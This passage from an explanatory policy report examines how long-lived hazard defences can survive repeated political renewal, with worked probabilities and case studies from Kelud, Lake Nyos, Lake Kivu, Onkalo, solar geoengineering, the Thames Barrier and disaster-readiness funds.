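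A project's cost could matter more to voters than its length. The first ring of power stations in the Yellowstone plan would cost $3.46 billion, or about 20 cents a year for each American if spread over its fifty-year life. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters would hardly notice that. Michael Poland of the USGS thinks a hundred times that price is more realistic, which would be about $20 a year for each American. That is more per person than the federal government spent on all disaster relief in the period Healy and Malhotra studied, and no evidence shows that voters would accept it for a benefit they would never see.

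## Keeping a project running for generations

A two-century project has to last through about fifty four-year terms of government. Each new government can keep paying for it or let it lapse. Almost everyone who remembers why it began will have died by the halfway point.

### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose each renewal succeeds with probability p, whatever happened at earlier ones. The chance that n renewals in a row all succeed is then:

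pⁿ

| Renewals | Each succeeds 99.9% of the time | 99% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 terms (32 years) | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| 50 terms (200 years) | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 320 rebuilds, one every 50 years (16,000 years) | 73% | 4% | effectively zero |

The last row is the plan to cool Yellowstone, which needs a new ring of power stations every fifty years. For even odds of completing all 320 rebuilds, each would need a 99.8% chance of success. That means one failure about every 23,000 years on average, more than four times as long as people have had writing, so no institution has a record long enough to show such reliability.

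The formula assumes that renewals are independent, but in practice they aren't. Some projects have stronger support than others, and those are mostly the ones that survive their first few renewals. Suppose half of all projects have a 99% chance of being renewed each time and the other half have a 91% chance. About 31% of the projects would last fifty terms, compared with 8% if every project had the average chance of 95%.

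Support can also decline over time. If the chance of renewal starts at 99% and drops by a tenth of a percentage point each term, it is about 94% by the fiftieth term. The chance of lasting all fifty terms is then 17%, compared with 61% if the chance of renewal stays at 99%. The prevention cycle, in which spending surges after a disaster and then fades, suggests that this decline is a danger for projects when nobody remembers the disaster that prompted them.

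The formula also treats the first lapse as the end, although people can restart a project. The next table assumes a lapsed project has a fixed chance of restarting each term. It shows the share of time the project would run in the long term, and how long people would need on average to put in 200 years of work.

| Chance of continuing each term | Chance of restarting each term | Share of time running | Time to complete 200 years of work |
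|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 98% | 204 years |
| 95% | 50% | 91% | 220 years |
| 95% | 10% | 67% | 300 years |

A project with a 95% chance of continuing through each four-year period has only an 8% chance of running for 200 years without a break. If it can restart and its lapses are usually short, though, the project takes only about a tenth longer than planned. For projects that can restart, the length of the lapses matters as much as their number.

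### What an interruption does

A lapse in a cumulative measure causes only those delays, because earlier progress isn't lost, but a lapse in a maintained measure brings the danger back at once. In the middle row of the table, a maintained measure would leave people unprotected for about 18 of the 200 years.

The risk from going 18 years without protection depends on how often the hazard occurs. Supereruptions occur about once every 17,000 years on average, so the chance of one in that time is about 0.1%. For a volcano that erupts every 23 years on average, the expected number of eruptions over the same period is about 0.8.

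### The tunnels at Kelud

The Indonesian volcano Kelud has erupted about that often since 1901. Its 1919 eruption threw some 40 million cubic metres of water out of the crater lake, and mudflows killed more than 5,000 people. *The Eruption of Mount Kelud and It's Impacts in Blitar 1919-1922* (Nihayatul, Supriyono and Rinardi) describes mudflows that ran 38 km from the summit and wrecked more than 100 villages. Engineers drained the lake after the disaster.

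Work on a tunnel to drain Mount Kelud's crater lake began in 1921, according to USGS's *Volcano hazard mitigation program in Indonesia* (1990). By 1926 a series of tunnels through the crater wall had cut the lake to less than 2 million cubic metres. *Defusing Mount Kelud*, from all-geo, reports that mudflows from the next big eruption, in 1951, travelled less than 5 km, so the tunnels were still effective a quarter of a century after engineers finished them.

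The 1951 eruption blocked the tunnels and deepened the crater, and by 1966 the lake had grown to about 20 million cubic metres, ten times its volume in 1926. Mudflows in 1966 killed about 300 people, or more than 200 according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2020).

The authorities were still working on the lake in the 1960s. Discover's *Indonesian Eruption Update for February 11, 2014* (2014) says that workers dug new tunnels that decade, and that these may have made the 1966 eruption worse. A deeper tunnel was ready by 1967, and in 2007 the lake still held only about 2.5 million cubic metres.

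all-geo describes the destruction in 1966 as almost back to the level of 1919. The number of deaths does not fit that description. The lake held half as much water as in 1919, but the eruption killed about 6% as many people, so something besides the volume of water must have helped, such as better warning or fewer people in the path of the mud.

Later eruptions repeatedly changed what the engineers had to do. In November 2007 lava began to rise through the lake, and Hidayati, Basuki and colleagues (2009), in *Emergence of Lava Dome from the Crater Lake of Kelud Volcano*, found that by the following August it had formed a dome 489 metres wide that filled almost the whole lake. This left the engineers with little water to manage until February 2014, when an explosive eruption destroyed the dome and water began to collect in the crater again.

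The assumption of independent renewals fails badly at Kelud because the event that tests the defence also destroys it. After every eruption, people have to repair the drains before the next one. If they managed that 90% of the time, they would have only a 35% chance of being ready for ten eruptions in a row, which is a little over two centuries at Kelud. Even working tunnels don't prevent the mudflows that form when rain washes fresh ash downhill, which Shimoda (2026), in *History and Development of Drainage Tunnels for the Crater Lake*, distinguishes from the rare ones that burst from a crater lake during an eruption.

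### Degassing Lakes Nyos and Monoun

The danger at Lakes Nyos and Monoun in Cameroon came from a store of dissolved gas that engineers could deplete. Carbon dioxide from volcanic sources seeps into the bottom of the lakes, where the weight of the water above keeps it dissolved. If something disturbs the layers, deep water rises, the pressure on it falls and the gas bubbles out. The bubbles drag up more deep water, and within hours the lake can release a cloud of gas that is heavier than air and flows down the valleys. A release from Monoun killed 37 people in 1984. Two years later, gas from Nyos suffocated about 1,700 people and 3,000 livestock.

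Scientists proposed a remedy within a year, at a UNESCO meeting in Cameroon. A pipe runs from the surface to the deep water, and a pump starts the water moving up it. As the water rises, dissolved gas forms bubbles, which make the water in the pipe lighter than the lake water around it. The heavier water outside then keeps pushing the water up the pipe, so the pump can be switched off. The gas escapes gradually in a fountain at the surface.

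According to Cassidy and colleagues, the French engineer Michel Halbwachs and his team first used a garden hose to show that this worked at the two lakes, about three years after the meeting. More and wider pipes followed, with money from the United Nations Development Programme. Nyos got its first permanent pipe in 2001 and two more in 2011. By 2018, 32 years after the disaster at Nyos, both lakes were fully degassed.

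The main worry was that an uncontrolled siphon might stir the whole lake and set off the eruption it was meant to prevent. Engineers thought this unlikely because in the 1960s people had extracted methane the same way from Lake Kivu, on the border of Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, without causing an eruption. They also increased the flow gradually and monitored the lakes.

Thirty-two years is eight four-year terms, and a project with a 95% chance of surviving each renewal would have about a one-in-three chance of ending early. Several features made this project easier to sustain. The gas powered the pipes, so they needed no fuel and kept working between visits. Each pipe made the lake safer from its first day, and anyone on the shore could see the fountain. Cassidy and colleagues also credit supervision by UNESCO, which did not depend on the next election in any one country.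 Above all, progress was cumulative, so a gap in funding would have left the lakes no worse than when work stopped, apart from the slow seepage of new gas.

That seepage continues, so someone has to keep measuring the gas even in a "fully degassed" lake and be ready to remove it. Measurements from before the degassing suggest that Nyos would take about a century to refill, though a lake can become dangerous well before it is full. The old removal method also becomes less effective as the gas runs low, because it relies on the gas to lift the water. When the fountains at Monoun died down, engineers installed a solar-powered pump to keep drawing up the deep water. If everyone neglected Nyos for one four-year term, roughly 4% of the gas would return. People could make up for that lapse later, but at Kelud they could not do so once the volcano had erupted.

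Companies at Lake Kivu have a different motive for upkeep because they extract methane for fuel. Cassidy and colleagues cite an estimate that the gas could be worth $42 billion over fifty years. That income should keep the pipes running long after people stop thinking about the danger. But it also encourages operators to extract gas in whatever way is most profitable, and some scientists worry that returning the used water at the wrong depth could disturb the lake's layers.

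### Nuclear waste and a design without successors

Spent nuclear fuel takes on the order of 100,000 years to become about as radioactive as the uranium ore it came from. Today most of it sits in pools of water or in steel and concrete casks, which are safe as long as people guard, check and eventually replace them. If the casks needed replacing once a century, 100,000 years would require 1,000 replacements. If each replacement had a 99% chance of being done, the chance of completing all of them would be about 0.004%.

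Geological disposal is meant to keep nuclear waste contained without later generations having to maintain anything. At Onkalo, on the Finnish island of Olkiluoto, the waste company Posiva plans to seal spent fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them in holes in the bedrock more than 400 metres down. Bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, will fill the space around each canister and keep water from flowing past it. Crews will then fill the tunnels with clay and close them. Copper corrodes very slowly in deep groundwater, which contains almost no oxygen. If a canister leaks, the clay and rock should hold back most of the radioactive material while it decays.

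Finland's repository for spent nuclear fuel will take generations to complete. Finland chose the site in 2000, excavation began in 2004, and its operator, Posiva, expects to fill the repository over about a century. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021 and began a trial run with dummy fuel in 2024, but the Finnish nuclear regulator's safety review overran several deadlines. At the start of 2026, Posiva still had no operating licence and had placed no spent fuel in the repository.

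Filling a nuclear waste repository over a century would span 25 four-year political terms. If the work had a 99% chance of continuing through each term, it would have a 78% chance of never lapsing. Even if it stopped halfway, the canisters already in sealed tunnels would stay where they were, and only the fuel still at the surface would need guarding.

Critics question whether the barriers will last as long as predicted. In Sweden, which plans to use the same design, some corrosion scientists argued that copper could corrode faster than expected even without oxygen. A court raised the issue in 2018, and the government approved the repository in 2022. People might also drill into the site after everyone has forgotten what is there. A sealed repository is hard to inspect or reopen, which would limit later generations' freedom to choose a better method.

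That last objection has some force because keeping a choice open is valuable. But the choice stays open only if competent people are there to make it for the next 100,000 years, and there is little reason to expect that when the project has to be renewed so many times. Sealing the waste is the better option if the barriers are even moderately reliable. Few other hazards can be handled this way, since it works only when the danger is a fixed amount of material that people can put somewhere and leave.

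### How long solar geoengineering would have to last

Solar geoengineering is close to the opposite case. The most studied method would use aircraft to spray reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so spraying has to continue as long as people want the cooling. Meanwhile, the carbon dioxide that causes the warming stays in the air for centuries or longer.

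Supporters usually present the method as temporary. It would hold the temperature down while the world cut its emissions to zero and then removed enough carbon dioxide to make the cooling unnecessary. How long that takes depends on how much excess warming there is and how fast people can remove the gas. At about 0.45 °C of cooling for each trillion tonnes removed, a rough guide is:

years of removal ≈ excess warming ÷ 0.45 °C × 1,000 billion tonnes ÷ tonnes removed per year

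| Excess warming | Net removal of 5 billion tonnes a year | 10 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 °C | 130 years | 67 years | 33 years |
| 0.9 °C | 400 years | 200 years | 100 years |

These figures leave out the decades of spraying that would come before emissions reach net zero, and the time needed to build up removal from today's 2 billion tonnes a year.

Baur, Nauels and colleagues (2023), in *The deployment length of solar radiation modification*, estimated in much more detail how long solar geoengineering would have to continue. They took 355 emissions scenarios that match governments' pledges for 2030 and then diverge, and extended each to the year 2500 with different limits on carbon removal, up to 40 billion tonnes a year. They ran every scenario through 600 versions of a simple climate model to cover uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds. In each of the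 213,000 runs, solar geoengineering started no earlier than 2030 and continued as long as warming would otherwise exceed 1.5 °C.

The runs needed geoengineering for anywhere from zero to more than 470 years, and 470 years was the longest duration the study could measure. About 5% of the runs needed none, and 15% had not finished by 2500. In the scenarios that match current ambition, with 2.4 °C of warming by 2100, every run took at least a century, and the middle half took between 159 and 294 years. The 159 and 294 figures exclude runs that went past 470 years, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

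*Solar Radiation Modification*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gave an estimate of 245 to 315 years. It used three scenarios that followed current policies until 2100 and then removed between 5 and 11.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At its peak, the geoengineering would have had to offset about three-quarters of the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide. The range is narrow because the study tried so few scenarios, so the wider 2023 range is a better guide to what anyone could know when the project began.

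In the 2023 study, no single factor determined how long deployment lasted. Very high emissions always led to long deployments, but low emissions did not guarantee short ones, because carbon removal might be slow or the climate might respond weakly to it. Large-scale removal did little to shorten the shortest deployments, since it takes decades to build. Even when warming would have peaked at around 1.8 °C, only 0.3 °C above the target, half of the runs needed between 96 and 195 years of deployment.

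Baur and colleagues assume a fixed target of 1.5 °C rather than predicting what governments will do. A later generation might accept more warming and stop spraying sooner. Their simple model also leaves out much of the climate's detail. But the central result follows from how much carbon must be removed, and using a different climate model would not reduce that amount much. Governments that began spraying in the 2030s would commit people to continuing it for a century or more without knowing when they could stop.

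If a project has a 99% chance of being renewed each term, it has a 78% chance of running for a century without interruption. For the earlier estimate of 245 to 315 years, the chance is 54% at 245 years and 45% at 315.

### What happens if the spraying stops

Of the measures that have to be maintained, solar geoengineering is the hardest to keep safe because of the danger of termination shock. According to *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018), such a shock requires the cooling to be large, to stop suddenly, and to stay off for many months.

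The limit on how much cooling can safely be stopped at once comes from the rule that about half of the warming from a sudden change arrives within ten years. If people can tolerate an extra 0.2 °C in a decade, they can safely switch off up to 0.4 °C of cooling at once. Stopping 0.9 °C at once would add about 0.45 °C in the first decade, close to the peak rate expected under extremely high emissions. People could avoid this by phasing the spraying out over 50 years for each degree, but that would add another twelve terms of office in which something could go wrong.

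Two delays make a short interruption in spraying less dangerous. The particles leave the stratosphere gradually, with about 92% remaining after a month and about half after eight months. The oceans then take years to warm. In 2026, SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* cited a model in which a one-year interruption reduced the cooling by only about 20%, even though well over half of the particles would be gone by then. The cooling recovered soon after spraying resumed. If spraying never resumed, temperatures would rebound over about a decade, and many species would struggle to keep up. In one study cited by SRM360, they would have to move almost three times as fast as under moderate climate change to stay in a suitable climate.

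The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, estimated in a November 2025 briefing that a sudden end to large-scale deployment could raise temperatures by 1 to 2 °C within a couple of decades. Neither assessment has overturned the 2018 conclusion that a stop does little harm if it lasts a few months but a great deal if it lasts several years.

### Backups and who would keep them

Parker and Irvine argue that governments could keep any interruption to spraying short. Hundreds of aircraft would fly from bases around the world, so a local attack or earthquake would stop only some of them. Several countries could keep spare aircraft and equipment, and any one of them could resume spraying within the restart window. They assume the hardware would cost about $50 billion, plus $12.5 billion a year to run. The first year would cost more than 1% of the combined output of the world's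 twenty largest economies only if that output fell by more than 90%. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%.

Parker and Irvine also think a deliberate stop is unlikely. Where several countries can spray, a government that wants to end the cooling has to force all the others to stop too. Parker and Irvine admit that a poor country suffering droughts from the spraying could not end it either.

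The philosopher Catriona McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that these "relatively simple" policies assume decades or centuries of trust between states. Spreading the work around the world would create more points of failure, for example if China built the aircraft, Russia the nozzles and Iran the sulphur compounds. A complete second system would double the cost and need its own inspectors. States that kept separate backups might end up in an arms race, because each would have the power to set the world's temperature. A state might even sabotage the shared system so that its own backup could take over.

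McKinnon also doubts that governments will pay for something merely because they can afford it, since they could have afforded to cut emissions decades ago. She argues that planners have no right to assume that cooperation will succeed when the losses could be enormous and would fall on other people, though she does not claim to know that it will fail.

Her objection is strongest against a shared system with parts in many countries. A single state could keep a complete backup without trusting anyone. The sabotage she describes would cause a termination shock only if the saboteur then failed to resume spraying, and a state that wanted to control the planet's temperature would have good reason to resume. A conflict over how much to cool the planet is more likely. But spending on a backup that nobody uses tends to fall as memories fade, and the backup would need renewing for as long as the main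 system ran. Parker and Irvine themselves mention the levees of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where rich countries failed to take precautions they could afford.

### A second catastrophe

Backups work well when they fail independently. Suppose three countries each keep one, and each is ready 90% of the time. The chance that all three fail is then 0.1%, and the system has a 99% chance of surviving ten interruptions. But suppose one interruption in twenty comes from an event that disables every backup at once. The chance of surviving all ten falls to 59%, and adding more backups of the same kind would barely raise it.

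In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) call termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if aerosol injection stopped, a latent risk because it stays dormant until another disaster sets it off. An extreme solar storm like that of 1859 could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics over much of the world, and might ground high-altitude flights for months. A nuclear war would destroy equipment and leave few governments willing to cooperate. Its smoke would first cool the planet even further, but as the smoke cleared, the planet would heat up rapidly without the aerosol particles. A severe enough pandemic could leave too few people to run the system.

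Particles from a large volcanic eruption would add to the cooling, so operators would have to cut back the spraying within weeks, and perhaps increase it in the opposite hemisphere to keep rainfall patterns stable. They would have to agree on this while the eruption was disrupting trade and transport.

After any of these disasters, governments would have more urgent things to do than restart the spraying, which is why Tang and Kemp doubt Parker and Irvine's argument from cost. They cite an estimate that three billion more doses of Covid vaccine would have cost at most $120 billion and brought $17.4 trillion in benefits, yet governments did not produce enough. A share of national output is also a poor measure of what a country can do after a solar storm, because it may have the money but no working airfields.

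The longer the spraying has to continue, the more likely it is that a disaster will interrupt it. Tang and Kemp report estimates of the chance of an extreme solar storm that range from 0.46% to 20.3% over roughly a decade. If those rates held for 200 years, the chance of at least one storm would be between 9% and 99%. One model of accidental war between the United States and Russia gives a chance of 0.9% a year, or more than 80% over 200 years. These extrapolations are too long to take literally, and many of these events would not stop the spraying for long enough to matter. But even a 0.1% annual chance of a disaster that stopped the spraying for years would add up to 18% over 200 years, compared with 3% over 30 years.

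Tang and Kemp agree with Parker and Irvine that the danger depends on how much warming the particles offset. They consider the risk from a small, well-coordinated deployment negligible. By Parker and Irvine's threshold of 0.4 °C, a world that would otherwise peak at 1.8 °C could use solar geoengineering to stay at 1.5 °C without risking a termination shock if it stopped suddenly, even if it needed the cooling for more than a century. A world on course for 2.4 °C would need at least 0.9 °C of cooling, more than twice the threshold. Cutting emissions before spraying began would therefore do more to make solar geoengineering safe than keeping spare aircraft.

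## Policies that fit long projects and sudden hazards

Nuclear waste decays and heat moves through rock at rates that governments cannot speed up. Governments can still choose projects that pay for themselves along the way, set decision dates in advance, protect funding from yearly politics, and prepare for a disaster that strikes before the work is finished.

### Early returns at Lake Kivu

A slow project is easier to sustain if it produces something people need now. At Lake Kivu in central Africa, companies sell the methane that helps make the lake dangerous. *On the risk of a dissolved gas-triggered limnic eruption in Lake Kivu* (Saboorian-Jooybari and Hassanzadeh, 2025) estimates that the lake holds about 60 cubic km of methane and 300 cubic km of carbon dioxide, measured at surface pressure, with 5.7 million people living in the surrounding catchment. The company KivuWatt has extracted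 the methane commercially since 2016. According to The New Times' *More 100 MW to Be Generated From Lake Kivu Methane*, the gas supplied about 21% of Rwanda's electricity in 2025, from two plants with a combined capacity of 82 megawatts (MW).

The estimate that the gas could be worth $42 billion over fifty years comes from the Expert Working Group on Lake Kivu Gas Extraction's *Management Prescriptions for the Development of Lake Kivu Gas Resources* (2009), a set of rules that scientists and engineers wrote for the two governments. The estimates range from $7 billion to $42 billion, depending on how efficiently operators extract the gas and turn it into power. To earn $42 billion in revenue, before any costs, plants would have to produce 960 MW continuously for fifty years and sell the electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour. On the same terms, today's 82 MW would earn about $3.6 billion.

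Revenue has kept the extraction going, but progress is still slow. At the working group's conversion rates, generating 82 MW uses 0.2 to 0.3 cubic km of methane a year. At that rate, removing as much methane as the lake now holds would take 220 to 310 years, not counting new gas. The working group wanted about 500 MW as quickly as possible because a volcanic event could trigger a gas eruption.

The need for revenue can also conflict with safety, most directly over how deep to return the water. Operators pump up deep water, separate the gas and return the water to the lake. *This African lake may literally explode* (Mousa, 2024) reports that some researchers consider it safer to return the water deep down, but this dilutes the methane that companies hope to sell later. Returning it higher up, as KivuWatt does, keeps the methane concentrated, but the returned water sinks and stirs the layers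 that hold the gas down.

Martin Schmid, a Swiss lake scientist, considers KivuWatt's method safe at its present scale and calls the choice political. Philip Morkel, an engineer whose company is seeking money for a rival project, warns that more plants of this kind could do irreversible damage. Both men helped write the 2009 rules.

Measurements give some support to concerns about methane extraction. *Monitoring the impacts of methane extraction on the stability of stratification*, by Doda, Mugisha and colleagues, examined 2,524 profiles of the lake's water from 2008 to 2022. It found that the returned water had formed a new salty layer just above the main boundary between the lake's layers, and that this boundary was slowly sinking. Models had predicted both changes, but the changes seem to be happening faster than expected. Under the 2009 rules, operators were to avoid deliberately moving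 salt between zones and were not to reduce the lake's overall stability by more than 25%.

Dependence on the income makes it harder to stop. TerraDaily's *Peril and promise* reports that KivuWatt considered shutting down during a volcanic eruption but did not. The plant then supplied about 30% of Rwanda's electricity, so a precautionary shutdown would have caused blackouts.

The income will also shrink before the work ends. The working group expected output to fall to between 15% and 20% of its fifty-year level once operators had used up the old store, because only newly formed methane would be left. It also thought that safety would one day require removing gas from a shallower zone, where extraction may never be profitable. A levy collected while output is high could pay for that removal. The working group proposed a similar arrangement, in which sale proceeds and royalties would go first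 to a joint regulator and to monitoring.

There is probably time to choose the right method of returning water to Lake Kivu after gas extraction. Bärenbold, Boehrer and colleagues (2020), in *No increasing risk of a limnic eruption at Lake Kivu*, found that gas concentrations are close to steady. Saboorian-Jooybari and Hassanzadeh simulated the next 500 years and found that methane in the deepest zone would rise by about a third but remain far below the level at which bubbles form. Their model leaves out volcanic shocks and the extraction itself, so it shows only that the lake is unlikely to erupt if nothing disturbs it. Rwanda plans to build plants that would add another 100 MW. Because the pipes sit at fixed depths and are expensive to move, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo should agree on one method of returning the water before anyone builds those plants.

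Geothermal power from a magma reservoir would create a similar conflict. A safety engineer would want to cool the rock and move on to the next ring of wells, but the owner would want to keep the old wells hot and productive for as long as possible.

### Stages and triggers on the Thames

Another approach is to divide a project into steps and agree beforehand what will trigger each one. This keeps choices open while people learn, without letting the politicians in office at the time decide every delay.

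London's flood defences are a well-developed example. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected the city from tidal surges since the early 1980s. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, covers the barrier and the walls and embankments along the river. It is designed for about 90 cm of sea-level rise by 2100, with options for up to 2.7 metres. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* estimate that 1.42 million people benefit and that their homes are worth £321 billion.

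The Environment Agency revised the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2023. The table combines dates from the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023).

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
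| Choose how to replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The sea is rising faster than it used to. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives an average rise of 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 mm between 1911 and 2018. The original plan had allowed for such a rise, so the 2070 date stayed the same. But the upstream deadline moved, because the barrier has to close more often as the sea rises. Higher walls upstream would let it stay open on more tides.

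The earlier date for choosing a replacement shows the value of working backwards from a deadline. The agency now allows thirty years between the choice and the finished barrier, up from twenty. Without a review, the choice might have been left until 2050, ten years too late.

A trigger has to account for how fast the danger is growing as well as its present level. Suppose a barrier can cope with another 30 cm of sea-level rise and takes thirty years to replace. At 3.6 mm a year, the sea will take 83 years to rise that far, so work on the replacement can wait 53 years. At 10 mm a year from the same starting level, it will take only thirty years, and work has to start at once.

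Under the Environment Agency's *Aims and objectives*, officials review the warning indicators every five years and update the plan at least every ten. The agency published a summary of its 15-year review in August 2026. If it keeps to the five-year schedule, it will complete two more reviews before the decision due in 2040.

The plan can still fail because a deadline does not guarantee funding for a wall. A later government that is short of money can postpone the date and blame scientific uncertainty. The defences are also deteriorating faster as the climate changes. Publishing the threshold and the reason for every change of date would make it easier to spot delays caused by a lack of money.

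Triggers also need a signal that arrives early enough for the planned response. Sea-level rise can be seen decades ahead, but a supereruption might come with only weeks of reliable warning, far too little time to cool the magma. Governments could still use a trigger for a cheap measure, such as buying extra grain if the ground began to swell at a volcano known for very large eruptions. Most such alarms would be false, but little of the money would be wasted.

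### Protected money

Heerma van Voss recommends stable funding and more autonomous expert bodies to end the cycle in which spending on prevention surges after a disaster and then fades. How well this works depends heavily on the details, as two national funds show.

In the United States, a 1982 law made nuclear power companies pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for the disposal of their waste. The charge raised about $750 million a year, and the Nuclear Waste Fund now holds more than $40 billion. The government was supposed to start collecting the spent fuel in January 1998 but has still not opened a repository. Work on the chosen site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, stopped around 2010 after years of opposition from the state, and the charge ended in 2014 after a court ruling. Taxpayers have paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages for the delay.

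The law protected the fund's income but not its spending. Congress had to approve every withdrawal, and for most of the fund's life budget rules counted withdrawals against the same limits as spending on other programmes. Any money spent on the repository therefore left that much less for other programmes, even though electricity customers had already provided it.

The Dutch Delta Fund pays for flood protection and freshwater supply, with a budget of well over €1 billion a year, planned more than a decade ahead. A law in force since 2012 requires a Delta Programme, which lists the planned work and which the government presents to parliament each year with the national budget. An independent Delta Commissioner prepares the proposals and reports on progress. Under another law, by 2050 nobody behind the main flood defences should face more than a one-in-100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood.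 Regional water boards, which have their own elections and taxes, share the cost of strengthening dikes.

Parliament can still cut the Delta Fund, and rising costs have put the 2050 target in doubt. But the money reaches the dikes, unlike the money in the American repository fund. This is partly because Dutch voters pay for dikes that protect many of them, while Nevada was asked to accept waste from the whole country. A better-designed American fund would have removed the budget obstacle but not the dispute over the site.

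A fund is more likely to work if it has a purpose set in law, a schedule and permission to spend without a new vote each year. Political agreement may matter as much. Ogami's review found that countries where parties routinely share power tend to put more emphasis on long-term investment, perhaps because today's opposition helped shape the policy and has less reason to reverse it. The pattern is similar where employers and unions take part in the negotiations. Most of this evidence comes from comparing countries, so it cannot rule out other causes.

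### Offices for future generations

Some countries have appointed people to speak for those not yet born. In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner with a seven-year term can review their work and make recommendations. The public bodies have to publish a response, but they can refuse to follow the recommendations.

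The commissioner's best-known success came in 2019, when the Welsh government rejected a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, had argued against it. The First Minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much her opposition influenced the decision.

Official evaluations have found limited progress. The Auditor General for Wales found in 2020 that public bodies were changing how they planned but needed to go further. A committee of the Welsh parliament reported in 2021 that short-term funding was one of the obstacles. In 2025 the Auditor General concluded that the law was still not producing the intended system-wide change.

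Finland's institution, the Committee for the Future, sits inside parliament. It was set up in 1993, became permanent in 2000, and has 17 members from across the parties. The government sends parliament a report on long-term issues once each term, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. It rarely handles bills. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found that the committee had considerable freedom to explore long-term problems but only weak links to ordinary lawmaking.

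Both institutions have lasted longer than some others. Israel's parliament let its commission for future generations lapse after a single term, from 2001 to 2006. Hungary created an independent commissioner in 2008 and downgraded the post to deputy ombudsman in 2012. Such a body may achieve little without annoying anyone, but annoying the government puts it at risk if an ordinary majority can abolish it.

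The evidence supports these offices as a cheap way to get long-term risks discussed, but it does not show that they can keep a costly project going. A dedicated fund with a duty to carry out specific work looks more promising for that.

### Binding people who had no vote

Every protected fund limits what later voters can do with their own taxes. People living in 2080 had no say in a law passed in 2030, and they may know far more about the danger than the legislators who passed it.

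One reply is that doing nothing also binds future voters. If this generation lets an ice sheet collapse, voters in 2080 cannot restore it. That reply justifies protecting measures that prevent physically irreversible damage, but not every project described as long-term, because supporters of almost any spending programme could claim that it benefits the future.

A reasonable compromise is to let the project continue by default and allow a later majority to end it openly, after an independent review and a fixed period of notice. Later voters would keep the final decision, but a project could no longer lapse just because nobody put it in the budget. If the default raised the project's chance of renewal each term from 95% to 99%, its chance of running for two centuries without a break would rise from 8% to 61%.

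The objection is weaker against cumulative measures than against large-scale solar geoengineering. Even if a future parliament repealed every law that supported the spraying, it could not stop quickly without causing a termination shock.

### Standing readiness

None of these arrangements would help much if a very large eruption happened next year. At the published rates, an eruption like Tambora's has a 1.7% to 3.1% chance of happening in the next twenty years. In *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice,' say experts* (2022), researchers from Cambridge and Birmingham call the lack of government investment in monitoring and response "reckless".

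Preparation suits hazards that people cannot prevent in time, such as volcanic eruptions, because it does not depend on knowing which volcano will erupt. *Large Volcanic Eruptions* (2013), a review by the American funder Open Philanthropy, pointed to monitoring, better forecasts and plans for food.

Good monitoring and public education save lives in smaller eruptions. Thousands of people left the danger zone on the Caribbean island of St Vincent shortly before La Soufrière exploded in 2021, and the eruption killed nobody directly. Much of the basic work on the largest eruptions still hasn't been done. Volcanologist Stephen Sparks told Open Philanthropy that scientists should identify more of the volcanoes that could produce such eruptions and study their interiors. Such work can be cheap; he estimated that the Global Volcano Model, a project to improve the record of past eruptions, had cost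 about $1 million.

Food is the larger problem. The world stores roughly 900 million tonnes of grain, which is less than four months of ordinary use, but much of that use is for animal feed and fuel. If people ate all the grain, each would need about 0.6 kg a day, or 1.8 billion tonnes a year for the whole population, and the stocks would last about six months. However, China holds around half of the stocks, and governments might refuse to export food during a famine.

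Buying an extra year of food, 1.8 billion tonnes of grain, would cost $450 billion at $250 a tonne, and storing it would cost another $36 billion a year at an assumed $20 a tonne. If a supereruption causes a $50 trillion loss once every 17,000 years on average, the expected damage is about $2.9 billion a year. Counting a billion deaths per eruption, valued at $1 million each, raises that to $62 billion. Supereruptions alone would justify the reserve only if it prevented most of those deaths, but the same grain would also help after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or an ordinary crop failure.

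Expanding food production after sunlight fades should cost less, because most of the money is spent only if the disaster happens. The options include growing hardier crops in warmer places, making sugar from wood in converted paper mills, and feeding methane to bacteria that produce protein. A 2024 modelling study led by Florian Jehn found that, after a nuclear war that blocked much of the sunlight, seaweed farms in tropical seas could grow the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months. People could eat only part of that directly, because seaweed contains so much iodine. The rest would replace animal feed and fuel crops.

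Stored grain can feed people while new food production expands. If no harvest came in, six months of grain would run out three to eight months before the seaweed farms reached full output. The real gap should be smaller, because some crops would survive most eruptions and the first farms would start producing earlier. Governments therefore need a reserve that lasts until new production is ready, which would cost far less than storing food for several dark years. Nobody has tried to expand production of any of these foods at close to the necessary speed, so pilot factories and farms are the obvious next step.

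Readiness decays, often because cutting upkeep looks like an easy saving. In 2006 California spent about $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and masks for a pandemic. In 2011 it cut the programme's upkeep, saving about $5.8 million a year, or 3% of the original cost. Much of the equipment was gone or out of date when Covid-19 arrived. Plans also lapse. Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic in 2016, produced 22 recommendations, but officials had completed only eight by June 2020.

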